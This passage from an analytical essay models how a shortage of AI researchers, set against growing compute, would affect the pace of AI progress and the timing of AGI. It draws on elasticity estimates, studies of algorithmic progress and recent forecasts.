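Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and L, the number of researchers, falls by 20 percent. If σ is 2.5, then ρ is 0.6, and 0.8^0.6 is about 0.875. The average of 0.875 and 1 is about 0.937, and raising that to the power 1/0.6 gives 0.90, so output falls by 10 percent. If σ is 0.1, then ρ is −9, and the same steps give 0.85, so output falls by 15 percent.

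| σ | Effect of losing 20% of researchers | Compute needed to make up for it | Effect of losing 90% of researchers | Compute needed to make up for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | −10% | 1.2 times as much | −54% | 2.5 times as much |
| 1 | −11% | 1.25 times as much | −68% | 10 times as much |
| 0.5 | −11% | 1.3 times as much | −82% | No amount is enough |
| 0.1 | −15% | No amount is enough | −89% | No amount is enough |

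If the number of researchers falls moderately, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute has little effect on how much progress slows at first. It matters much more for whether extra spending can offset the slowdown, and for what happens if the shortage becomes severe.

The table also assumes that the laboratory starts with researchers and compute in balance. If σ is 0 and a laboratory has enough compute to keep only 70 percent of its researchers busy, losing 20 percent of them does not slow it. A low elasticity therefore makes a labour shortage more damaging only if compute is plentiful.

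### Two opposite estimates from the same companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ by examining how compute per employee changed as pay rose relative to the price of compute. They used 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one year at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic or DeepSeek.

In one version of the analysis, researchers work with raw compute. In the other, they work with near-frontier experiments, whose number depends on research compute divided by the compute used to train the company's leading models. As those models grow, a realistic test of a new idea needs more compute.

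| What researchers need | Estimate of σ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | 2.58 | 0.34 |
| Near-frontier experiments | −0.10 | 0.18 |

The first estimate implies that researchers and compute are excellent substitutes. The second is negative, which is impossible in the model, but statistically indistinguishable from zero, so it implies that researchers and experiments are almost perfect complements.

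Both estimates reflect the growing share of research money that companies spent on compute. The first comes out high because raw compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If companies spent a larger share on compute even as it got cheaper, they must have been using it in place of researchers. The second comes out low because it is based on the cost of near-frontier experiments, which rose relative to pay because leading models grew faster than compute got cheaper. If companies spent a larger share on these experiments even as they got more expensive, they probably could not do without them.

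It isn't clear which version is right. The second is more realistic about how AI research works, since the benefits of some methods appear only in large models. Whitfill and Wu also point out that if the first version were correct, adding the size of training runs to the regression should not change the result, but the result changes completely. However, they have better data for the first version.

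The second estimate has a serious weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI's 2024 spending. This implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed. Holding training compute constant in the regression also holds research compute constant, so only the number of staff can vary. The estimate of −0.10 therefore shows only that, at a given level of compute, companies did not employ fewer people when pay was relatively high.

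Both versions also count all employees, including sales and operations staff, and estimate many salaries from job advertisements and similar sources. Because the data are this rough and cover only four companies, neither number deserves much confidence. The question was still open in October 2026, when *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) cited Whitfill and Wu on the possibility that compute for experiments limits AI progress, but left it to later research.

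The elasticity also limits what AI researchers could achieve. Whitfill and Wu consider an AI that can fully replace a human researcher, at a company whose stock of chips is fixed. In the notation used here, progress explodes under these conditions:

- If σ is above 1, λ has to be larger than β.
- If σ is exactly 1, λ × (1 − γ) has to be larger than β.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible.

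Replacing missing researchers is easier here too, because the compute for their experiments is still available, even if researchers and compute can hardly substitute for each other (σ close to zero). But the AI systems that replace researchers also need chips to run on, and those chips may have to come from the supply for experiments.

### What AI researchers expect

Another way to find out whether chips or people are scarcer is to ask researchers what slows them down. *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025), from the research organization Forethought, reports interviews with five current or former employees of leading AI companies. The interviewees imagined that their company had 30 AI copies of each employee, all thinking 30 times as fast as a person, for a total of 900 times as much research labour. Compute would keep growing at its usual pace, with enough extra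 to run the copies.

The researchers expected AI progress to become only 2 to 20 times as fast, and most said the main obstacle was the time experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for compute. They disagreed about how much more the copies could get out of the same chips. One thought people already choose experiments well and that noisy results limit how much better anyone could do. Others expected large gains if every experiment were as well designed as today's best.

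The constant-elasticity formula can roughly translate these answers into elasticities. With equal weights, λ equal to 1 and 900 times as much labour, it gives a factor of 2 if σ is 0.5 and a factor of 20 if σ is about 0.93. In both cases, losing 20 percent of researchers would reduce research effort by about 11 percent. So these researchers thought that people and compute were complements, but much less strongly than the second estimate by Whitfill and Wu implies.

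The interviews also suggest that whether researchers or compute limit progress depends on the kind of research. Small experiments need little compute and mostly take time to program, so more labour would produce many more of them. One researcher said that fine-tuning, in which developers adapt an existing model to a particular use, is limited more by talent than by compute. But small experiments cannot always replace large ones. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers works for GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A shortage of researchers would therefore presumably slow fine-tuning more than it would slow research on the largest training runs.

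The interviews covered only five people, all from the interviewers' professional networks, and Forethought thinks they best represent researchers who expect fast progress. They took place in March 2024, before reasoning models and capable coding agents.

### How much weight researchers have

Forecasters who need a single formula often use a Cobb-Douglas function, a compromise between Whitfill and Wu's two estimates. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), Ryan Greenblatt models AI software progress as proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. In that model, losing 20 percent of researchers while compute stays constant slows progress by about 12 percent.

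*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests a weight of 0.7 for researchers, because labour accounts for about 70 percent of American spending on research and development. With that weight, the loss would be 14 percent. But this is an average over all industries, and AI companies spend unusually large sums on compute. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI was spending roughly $13 billion a year on compute by mid-2025, or more than $4 million for each of its roughly 3,000 employees, although part of that compute served customers. Since the weights in a Cobb-Douglas function match the shares of spending, the right weight for researchers at an AI company could be well below 0.7.

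These calculations hold compute constant, but companies decide how much to buy. Tadepalli argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to give them more compute. Lorica reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain Anthropic's acceleration, but that conclusion does not cover compute used for research. When Tadepalli allows for extra research compute, the share of the acceleration that AI explains falls from METR's 80 percent to under 50 percent.

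The same reasoning applies to a shortage of researchers. If a company with 20 percent fewer researchers also bought 20 percent less compute, its research effort would fall by 20 percent. If it kept its research budget and researchers became more expensive, it would probably keep most of its compute, and the loss would stay near 12 percent.

A shortage of compute could slow progress as much as a shortage of researchers. Larsen and Dean propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) to slow AI down by limiting the share of compute that companies devote to making models more capable. They roughly estimate that a 15 percent limit starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Their example company devotes 64 percent of its compute to making models more capable. In Greenblatt's model, cutting that share to 15 percent would roughly halve the speed of software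 progress, as would losing about 70 percent of the researchers.

### How much progress comes from better algorithms

If most progress came from larger training runs, a shortage of people who improve algorithms would matter less. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) measured both kinds of progress by combining 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. It gave each model one number for capability and each benchmark one for difficulty, to compare models that had not been tested on the same benchmarks. It estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

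Because efficiency and compute multiply, the share of progress that comes from algorithms is

share = log(efficiency gain) ÷ (log(efficiency gain) + log(growth in training compute))

The table compares this estimate with Todd's figure of a tenfold gain every two years and with a 2024 study, also led by Ho, of language models from 2012 to 2023.

| Estimate | Efficiency gain | Growth in training compute | Share from algorithms |
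|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 study, 2012 to 2023 | 22,000 times in total | About 10 million times in total | 38% |
| Todd | 3.2 times a year | 5 times a year | 42% |
| Ho and colleagues, 2025 | 6 times a year | 5 times a year | 53% |

Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute at leading laboratories at fivefold a year. If compute only doubled each year and efficiency rose sixfold, efficiency would account for 72 percent of their combined growth, measured on a log scale.

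Anthropic may be closer to that case. In December 2026, Kaplan wrote that better algorithms had accounted for most of the growth in capability in recent years, and that most Claude models released in 2026 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026) reports his view that a company might stay at the frontier without any training run exceeding that amount. But Anthropic has not disclosed which new algorithms it used or how much each contributed, according to 自由時報's *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法* (2026).

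OpenAI's models have improved without better pretraining. 机器之心 notes that GPT-4o, o1 and o3 had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which researchers had to develop and which takes a lot of compute.

### Why researchers do not deserve all the credit

Even if algorithms account for a large share of AI progress, human researchers did not necessarily cause it, because some algorithms become more valuable when companies train larger models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to reproduce the 22,000-fold gain in efficiency by removing known improvements from a small model one at a time. Together, the improvements they tested accounted for a gain of less than 10-fold, and adding others from the literature brought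 the total to less than 100-fold.

The missing gains mostly appeared at larger scale. Gundlach and colleagues compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, an older design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. They extrapolated that its advantage would be about 350 times for the largest models of 2023. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more data added a factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could explain.

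Someone had to invent the transformer, but its advantage grew as companies bought more chips. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that most of the measured progress may have come from rising compute budgets rather than a steady stream of new ideas. If they are right, a smaller workforce would have slowed progress less than one would expect from the 22,000-fold figure, provided that it still made the few discoveries that mattered.

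The study's largest model had only 29 million parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, so the result depends on a very long extrapolation. The study also covers only pretraining up to 2023, not the later gains from reinforcement learning.

Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, accepts that growing compute inflates estimates of algorithmic progress, but expects the effect to be small when companies measure progress often. In his invented example, a company trains a model with 10^25 operations in 2025 and a better one with 3 × 10^25 in 2026. Matching the second model with the old algorithms would take 10^26 operations, so the new algorithms seem about 3.3 times as efficient. Tested at the 2025 scale, they are 2.5 times as efficient. Most of the measured progress remains because compute only tripled between the two measurements.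 Over eleven years, compute grew about ten-million-fold, so the effect that Gundlach and colleagues describe could be much larger.

Davidson is concerned with an intelligence explosion, in which algorithms improve much faster than companies can add chips. In a shortage of recruits, by contrast, companies could keep buying chips, so existing algorithms would keep becoming more valuable even if nobody invented new ones.

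Researchers rely heavily on experiments to develop new algorithms, and more compute lets them test more ideas at a realistic scale. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research because it is used for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning. AI also now does part of the research work.

Progress that seems to come from compute can also depend on researchers. Patel and Han argue that research on model design mattered mainly because it made larger amounts of compute usable. Large training runs tend to become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow, and researchers had to solve these problems before companies could train larger models.

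### Compute is growing faster than staff

The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* gives a newer figure, from November 2026, of 2.6-fold in a year, although the two may not cover exactly the same chips. Staff numbers have grown more slowly. If OpenAI's research staff double about every 19 months, as estimated earlier, they grow 1.55-fold a year, and compute per researcher grows 1.7- to 2.1-fold a year.

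In Greenblatt's model, compute provides almost two thirds of the growth in research effort if compute for experiments grows 2.6-fold a year, as total capacity does. Compute then contributes 0.45 × ln 2.6, or 0.43, and staff contribute 0.55 × ln 1.55, or 0.24.

This makes the shortage of recruits Todd describes less damaging than a calculation based on staff alone suggests. In that calculation, progress slows towards zero once the number of researchers levels off. But if compute keeps growing 2.6-fold a year, research effort keeps growing too, and algorithmic progress eventually settles at about 64 percent of its previous pace.

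That holds only if σ is at least 1. If σ is below 1, adding compute without adding researchers helps less and less, and progress eventually fades. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, research effort can never exceed twice its starting level, however many chips the company adds. The number of researchers would then limit progress, unless AI could do part of their work.

Whether chips or researchers are scarcer also depends on the size of training runs. When leading models need five times as much compute each year and total compute grows only 2.6-fold, companies can run fewer near-frontier experiments, and chips are the scarcer input. If leading models can stay below 10^26 operations, as Kaplan thinks possible, every new chip adds to the number of near-frontier experiments companies can run. Companies would then be more likely to run short of people who can design and interpret them.

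### Why compute growth may slow after 2028

Compute may not keep growing as fast as it has. In 2025, Epoch AI estimated that each tenfold increase in a company's compute adds about a year to the time between deciding to build and first using the chips. A small company can rent chips within days, but the largest projects need new power stations and eventually new chip factories.

| What the company has to do | Investment in compute | Time needed |
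|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | Almost none |
| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or power station | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Upgrade a chip factory | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new advanced chip factory | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

Investors are unlikely to commit hundreds of billions of dollars at once without knowing the return. Epoch AI expects them to increase spending in steps and wait for the results of each one, so longer construction times mean slower growth in compute.

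OpenAI had at least $15 billion worth of compute in 2025, and that was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate, it would pass $150 billion in 2028 and $300 billion in 2029, when new chip factories would be needed. A trillion-dollar computing cluster would follow in about 2030, but Epoch AI expects longer waits to delay it until about 2035. With that delay, spending on compute would grow about 1.5-fold a year on average, and computing power would grow somewhat faster because chips also improve.

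Companies can sometimes build data centres much faster than the usual one to two years. xAI finished its first Colossus data centre in 122 days. But Epoch AI's estimate leaves out the time it takes to train enough workers to expand chip production. A general shortage of skilled workers could therefore slow AI progress by limiting the supply of chips, even if the laboratories had all the researchers they wanted.

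Todd worries that growth in compute and recruitment will slow at about the same time. If the number of researchers stopped growing and compute grew only twofold a year instead of 2.6-fold, algorithmic progress in Greenblatt's model would eventually settle at just under half its old pace. It would settle at 64 percent if compute kept growing 2.6-fold. Larger training runs would also contribute less to AI progress if compute growth slowed.

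### When losing a researcher costs less

The calculations so far use λ = 1. With a lower λ, losing researchers would slow progress less. In a Cobb-Douglas function, the effect depends on the researchers' weight multiplied by λ. The table shows how much losing 20 percent of researchers would slow progress if compute stayed the same. A weight of 0.3 for researchers would fit a company that spends 70 percent of its research budget on compute.

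| Weight of researchers | λ = 1 | λ = 0.8 | λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 14% | 12% | 8% |
| 0.55 | 12% | 9% | 6% |
| 0.3 | 6% | 5% | 3% |

In every case, progress slows by a smaller percentage than the workforce shrinks. λ is probably below 1 in AI research, because leading companies keep many of their methods secret and so make some of the same discoveries separately. If three companies are each trying to fix the same instability in training, overall progress slows little when one team gives up.

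However, nobody has measured λ for AI research, and it may not be very low. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* reports Trammell's view that a lack of researchers and equipment has usually held technology back more than the difficulty of coordinating them. Even if λ is low, losing key researchers could slow progress more than the formula predicts, because it treats all researchers as equal. A laboratory that loses the few people who decide which experiments are worth running could waste much of its compute.

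## How much a smaller workforce would delay AGI

One can estimate the delay in years by adding up the work researchers would have done before reaching AGI and calculating how long a smaller workforce would take to do it. A 12 percent slowdown in progress would cause a longer delay the further away AGI is.

### Adding up researcher-years

Ignore compute and AI help for the moment, and set λ at 1. The growth rate of A is its yearly increase, dA/dt, divided by A. Multiplying both sides of the idea production function by A^β therefore gives

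A^(β−1) × dA/dt = α × R

Integrating from today, when technology is at A0, to the day it reaches A1, the level AGI requires, gives

total researcher-years needed = (A1^β − A0^β) ÷ (α × β)

In this model, AGI arrives once researchers have put in a fixed total number of years of work, whether 10,000 people work for ten years or 100,000 people work for one.

Nobody knows this threshold, but any forecast that includes a rate of hiring implies one. Suppose that AGI would arrive six years from the end of 2026 if the workforce grew by 30 percent a year. At that rate it doubles about every 2.6 years, which is within Todd's range. The work done by then would be

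(1.3^6 − 1) ÷ ln 1.3 = 14.6 years of today's workforce

If growth stopped today, the same work would take 14.6 years, and AGI would arrive in 2041 instead of at the end of 2032, a delay of more than eight years. A workforce that shrank by 1 percent a year would need 15.8 years, about one year longer, because in t years it would supply only (1 − e^(−0.01t)) ÷ 0.01 years of work at today's level.

The table repeats the calculation for other forecasts. Years are counted from when workforce growth ends, so the table also applies if hiring continues until 2030 and then stops.

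| Years to AGI if 30% growth continued | If the workforce stays constant | If it shrinks by 1% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.6 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 7.1 | 7.3 |
| 6 | 14.6 | 15.8 |
| 8 | 27 | 32 |
| 10 | 49 | 67 |
| 13 | 112 | Never |

If laboratories kept hiring until the end of 2030 and would otherwise have built AGI two years later, running out of recruits would delay them by only about seven months. The last row shows the opposite extreme, which is another form of Jones's ceiling. A workforce that shrinks by 1 percent a year can never do more total work than the starting workforce would do in 100 years, so it never builds AGI if AGI requires more work than that.

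The lower rows are less alarming than they look because they assume so much hiring. Thirteen years of 30 percent growth would multiply the workforce by 30, from roughly 10,000 frontier researchers to 300,000, which is more than half of all the AI authors and inventors Zeki counts outside China. Someone who expects AGI in 13 years probably does not expect that much hiring, and a forecast that assumes less hiring implies a lower threshold. If the workforce doubled every eight years and reached AGI in six, today's workforce could do the same work in 7.9 years, so ending growth would delay AGI by less than two years. If it doubled every year instead, the work done in those six years would take today's workforce 91 years.

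A λ below 1 shortens the delay, because the workforce's growth was contributing less to progress. With λ at 0.5, the six-year forecast becomes 9.1 years with a constant workforce and 9.3 with a shrinking one. The most that the shrinking workforce could ever contribute rises from 100 years of today's effort to 200.

Growing compute shortens the delay much more. In Greenblatt's model, with compute for experiments growing 2.6-fold a year, the six-year forecast becomes 7.4 years if hiring stops today. The 1 percent decline then adds less than a month. If compute and researchers are poor substitutes, the delay is longer.

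### How AI uplift changes the delay

The calculation so far also assumes that AI tools never help researchers more than they do today. The next table drops that assumption for a nearby AGI, which needs 14.6 years of work by today's workforce, and a distant one, which needs 150 years. It again sets λ at 1 and ignores compute.

| Uplift compared with today | Nearby AGI, constant workforce | Nearby AGI, shrinking 1% a year | Distant AGI, constant workforce | Distant AGI, shrinking 1% a year |
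|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 14.6 years | 15.8 years | 150 years | Never |
| Doubles at once, then stays there | 7.3 | 7.6 | 75 | 139 |
| Rises by 2% a year | 12.8 | 13.6 | 70 | 92 |
| Rises by 30% a year | 6.0 | 6.1 | 14.1 | 14.5 |

A single large improvement in research tools helps more than slow, steady improvement if AGI is near, but steady improvement helps more if AGI is distant and the workforce is shrinking. Doubling researchers' productivity once raises the limit on total future research from 100 years of today's effort to 200, whereas productivity growth of more than about 1 percent a year removes the limit.

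Todd describes something close to a one-time doubling in the case against rapid progress, in which AI makes coding ten times as fast but people still limit the speed of the other half of an engineer's work.

But uplift seems to be rising much faster than 2 percent a year. In surveys reported by 80,000 Hours, Anthropic staff estimated the uplift in coding at 1.25 and, seven months later, at 4. If coding is half of the work and the rest gets no faster, overall uplift rose from 1.1 to 1.6, or by 44 percent. Staff may overestimate how much the tools help, but even a fraction of that increase would offset a 1 percent decline in the workforce many times over.

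### An earlier forecast based on researcher-years

Before any of these surveys, *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021) linked the size of the workforce to the chance of AGI. Davidson estimated the chance of AGI by 2036 given only how much effort had gone into AI since 1956 and that it had not yet produced AGI. He defined AGI as software that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost.

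The method starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that after N failed attempts, the next attempt has a 1 ÷ (N + 2) chance of success. Counting each year from 1956 to 2020 as one attempt gives 64 failures, so the chance of AGI is 1 in 66 for the next year and about 20 percent by 2036. Davidson rejected this figure because the rule implies that AI research had a 50 percent chance of succeeding in its first year. With a first-year chance of 1 in 300, the probability by 2036 falls to about 4 percent.

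Counting each year as one attempt ignores how many researchers are working. Another version therefore defines an attempt as a 1 percent increase in the total researcher-years ever spent on AI. This definition is based on an equation like the one above, in which each further 1 percent of research improves technology by a roughly constant percentage once a field has done a lot of work. Davidson assumes that each such improvement is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI. The faster the workforce grows, the more attempts it makes each year.

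| Yearly growth in AI researchers | Chance of AGI by 2036 |
|---|---|
| 3% | 3.2% |
| 7% | 6.0% |
| 11% | 7.9% |
| 16% | 9.7% |
| 21% | 11% |

Davidson found no source that directly reported how fast the number of AI researchers had grown on average, so he based this range of growth rates on headcounts at particular times, conference attendance and numbers of papers. Davidson preferred 11 percent, based on the growth in peer-reviewed papers.

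Under the same formula, a workforce that had been growing by 11 percent a year and stopped growing in 2020 would have made about 99 attempts by 2036 instead of 168, and the chance of AGI would have been 4.9 percent instead of 7.9 percent. If the workforce had shrunk by 1 percent a year, the chance would have been 4.6 percent, so most of the loss comes from the end of growth, as in the calculation of delays.

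Since 2021, the leading companies have grown much faster than any rate in the table. OpenAI's total staff, for example, grew by roughly 70 percent a year through 2026. But faster hiring alone cannot explain why forecasts are now so much higher. Even 21 percent growth gives only an 11 percent chance of AGI by 2036, while Todd now thinks AGI by 2035 is more likely than not. The larger reason is that Davidson's method deliberately leaves out what AI systems can do. Davidson offered the result as a starting point to revise as other evidence came in, and AI has since solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

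Davidson has also built a newer, simpler model. Lifland and colleagues report that it predicts superintelligence in about a year if AI can keep improving its own software without more chips.

### What current forecasts imply

The shortest prominent timeline comes from the AI Futures Project. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues all predicted that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development. They define this as AI good enough that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. This second standard is at least as demanding as AGI, because they require the AI to beat top experts at virtually every task.

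Their main evidence is METR's study of Anthropic, from which they calculated that AI had made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given this less than a 4 percent chance of happening by November. They then estimated the date of a superhuman AI researcher in several ways:

| What they extrapolated | Date |
|---|---|
| AI's skill at choosing what to research | July to September 2027 |
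| Uplift reported by staff | Mid-2028 |
| Share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI automates | Late 2027 |
| Their full model, using only runs that match METR's estimate of the current speed-up | February 2027 |

The agreement between these dates is weaker evidence than it appears, because several of the methods depend on data from Anthropic. METR writes that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had multiple plausible interpretations. Lifland and colleagues warn that they published quickly and may have made errors, though they doubt any would change their main conclusions.

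In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress had run at about 65 percent of the pace predicted in their earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. They later revised the figure to about 75 percent. Leaving aside any automation of research, they also expected slower growth in human labour and training compute to hold progress back. This is the slowdown that worries Todd, but they expect AI to outweigh it.

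If the forecast of AGI by the end of 2027 is right, the supply of researchers hardly affects the date. A workforce growing 30 percent a year would do as much work by then as today's workforce could do in 1.14 years. A complete hiring freeze starting now would therefore delay AGI by about seven weeks. If the workforce instead shrank by 1 percent a year, the delay would be two or three days longer.

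Todd spreads the probability more widely. Assuming no major pause, he gives very rough odds of 40 percent for AI with transformative effects within the next few years, 30 percent for a medium scenario before 2036, and 30 percent for everything else. That last group includes a future where AI does clearly defined tasks superbly but cannot manage long, messy projects, and the world looks fairly normal for decades. He says these numbers can move by 25 percentage points depending on the day.

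The supply of researchers matters most in Todd's medium and long scenarios, where AI has not taken over research by the time hiring slows. Todd estimates that progress that used to take two years would take three to five if only compute growth slowed, and five to seven if growth in the research workforce also slowed dramatically. Similarly, under Greenblatt's formula, two years' worth of algorithmic progress would eventually take about six if the workforce stopped growing by 30 percent a year and compute growth fell from 2.6-fold to 1.5-fold a year. Todd's probabilities already include this slowdown, so adding a further delay to them would count it twice.

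According to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Google DeepMind researcher Ege Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. Full automation presumably includes physical work, so Erdil may expect AGI somewhat earlier. He gives about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, whereas Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project puts the chance above 50 percent.

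The main disagreement is over whether better AI can keep speeding up AI research while the supply of chips and real-world data stays roughly fixed. Erdil thinks the evidence is too weak to expect this feedback to continue through many orders of magnitude. If Erdil is right, human researchers will stay important for longer, and a shortage of recruits in the 2030s could cause a real delay. Even then, population decline would have very little time to affect progress before 2040.

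### When population decline would begin to matter

Smaller generations reduce the number of researchers slowly, because each year's recruits are only a small part of the workforce. If Fernández-Villaverde is right about births, the number of people turning 25 worldwide will start to fall around 2037. Suppose the number entering AI research then falls by 1 percent a year, everyone stays for 40 years, and the workforce had been stable until then.

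| Year | Reduction in the workforce | Total work lost since 2037 |
|---|---|---|
| 2047 | 1.2% | 2 weeks |
| 2057 | 4.7% | 4 months |
| 2067 | 10% | 1 year |
| 2077 | 18% | 2.4 years |

The last column gives the time a full workforce would need to do the missing work. Even if the number of recruits fell by 3 percent a year, that time would be less than a year by 2057.

By this calculation, demography has almost no effect on the date of AGI before the late 2040s, and delays it by more than a year only from about the late 2060s. The effect will come sooner in some countries, such as China, which could influence who leads in AI. But a small rise in the share of young people who choose AI research would cancel the worldwide effect for decades. A 5 percent increase in that share would offset the whole loss of workers in 2057.

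The table covers only people who work on AI, but Hanson's argument also concerns the wider economy that supplies chips and money. He expects that economy to start shrinking in the mid-2050s, so his deadline, too, matters only if current AGI forecasts are wrong by decades.

### What a pause or a slump would change

Every forecast above assumes that nobody deliberately stops AI development for long. Lifland and colleagues want an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, argues that laboratories should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft (Patel, *Paul Christiano*, 2026).

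A pause of a few years would delay AGI by about its own length, and population decline would have little effect in that time. The pause could shrink the workforce more by driving people out of the field. Suppose AGI had been six years away, but half of the researchers left during a pause and the workforce then resumed growing by 30 percent a year. AGI would take 8.2 years from the restart, over two years longer than if nobody had left. If the pause instead lasted ten years and falling births left the workforce 10 percent smaller, AGI would take 6.3 years from the restart, about four months longer than with a workforce that hadn't shrunk.

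The loss would also depend on what the pause prohibits. If governments capped training runs but allowed algorithmic research, researchers would keep their skills and some of the work would continue. A ban on algorithmic research, such as Christiano proposes, would stop that work, although some researchers could move to security or safety and return later. Existing AI tools would presumably remain available either way. If AI doubled researchers' productivity, it would offset almost 70 years of a 1 percent yearly decline in their number, so even a pause of several decades could still leave enough people to develop AGI.

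Investment could slump without anyone choosing it. *The five most important debates in AI right now* (Lee and Thompson, 2026) still lists whether AI is a bubble among the main open questions. According to Todd, an economic crisis, a war over Taiwan or a severe regulatory crackdown could delay larger training runs by several years. In February 2025, forecasts on the site Metaculus put the chance of an invasion of Taiwan before 2030 at 25 percent. Todd thinks an invasion would probably destroy most of the factories that make leading AI chips, but that new ones in the United States could restore supply within a couple of years.

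If a war left laboratories with too few chips for their researchers, losing some of those researchers would slow progress little at first. A financial slump is more likely to reduce the supply of researchers. Companies would cut junior posts and pay, giving students another reason to avoid computing. Someone who chose a different degree in 2028 because AI companies had stopped hiring might not be available in 2035, when investment had recovered.
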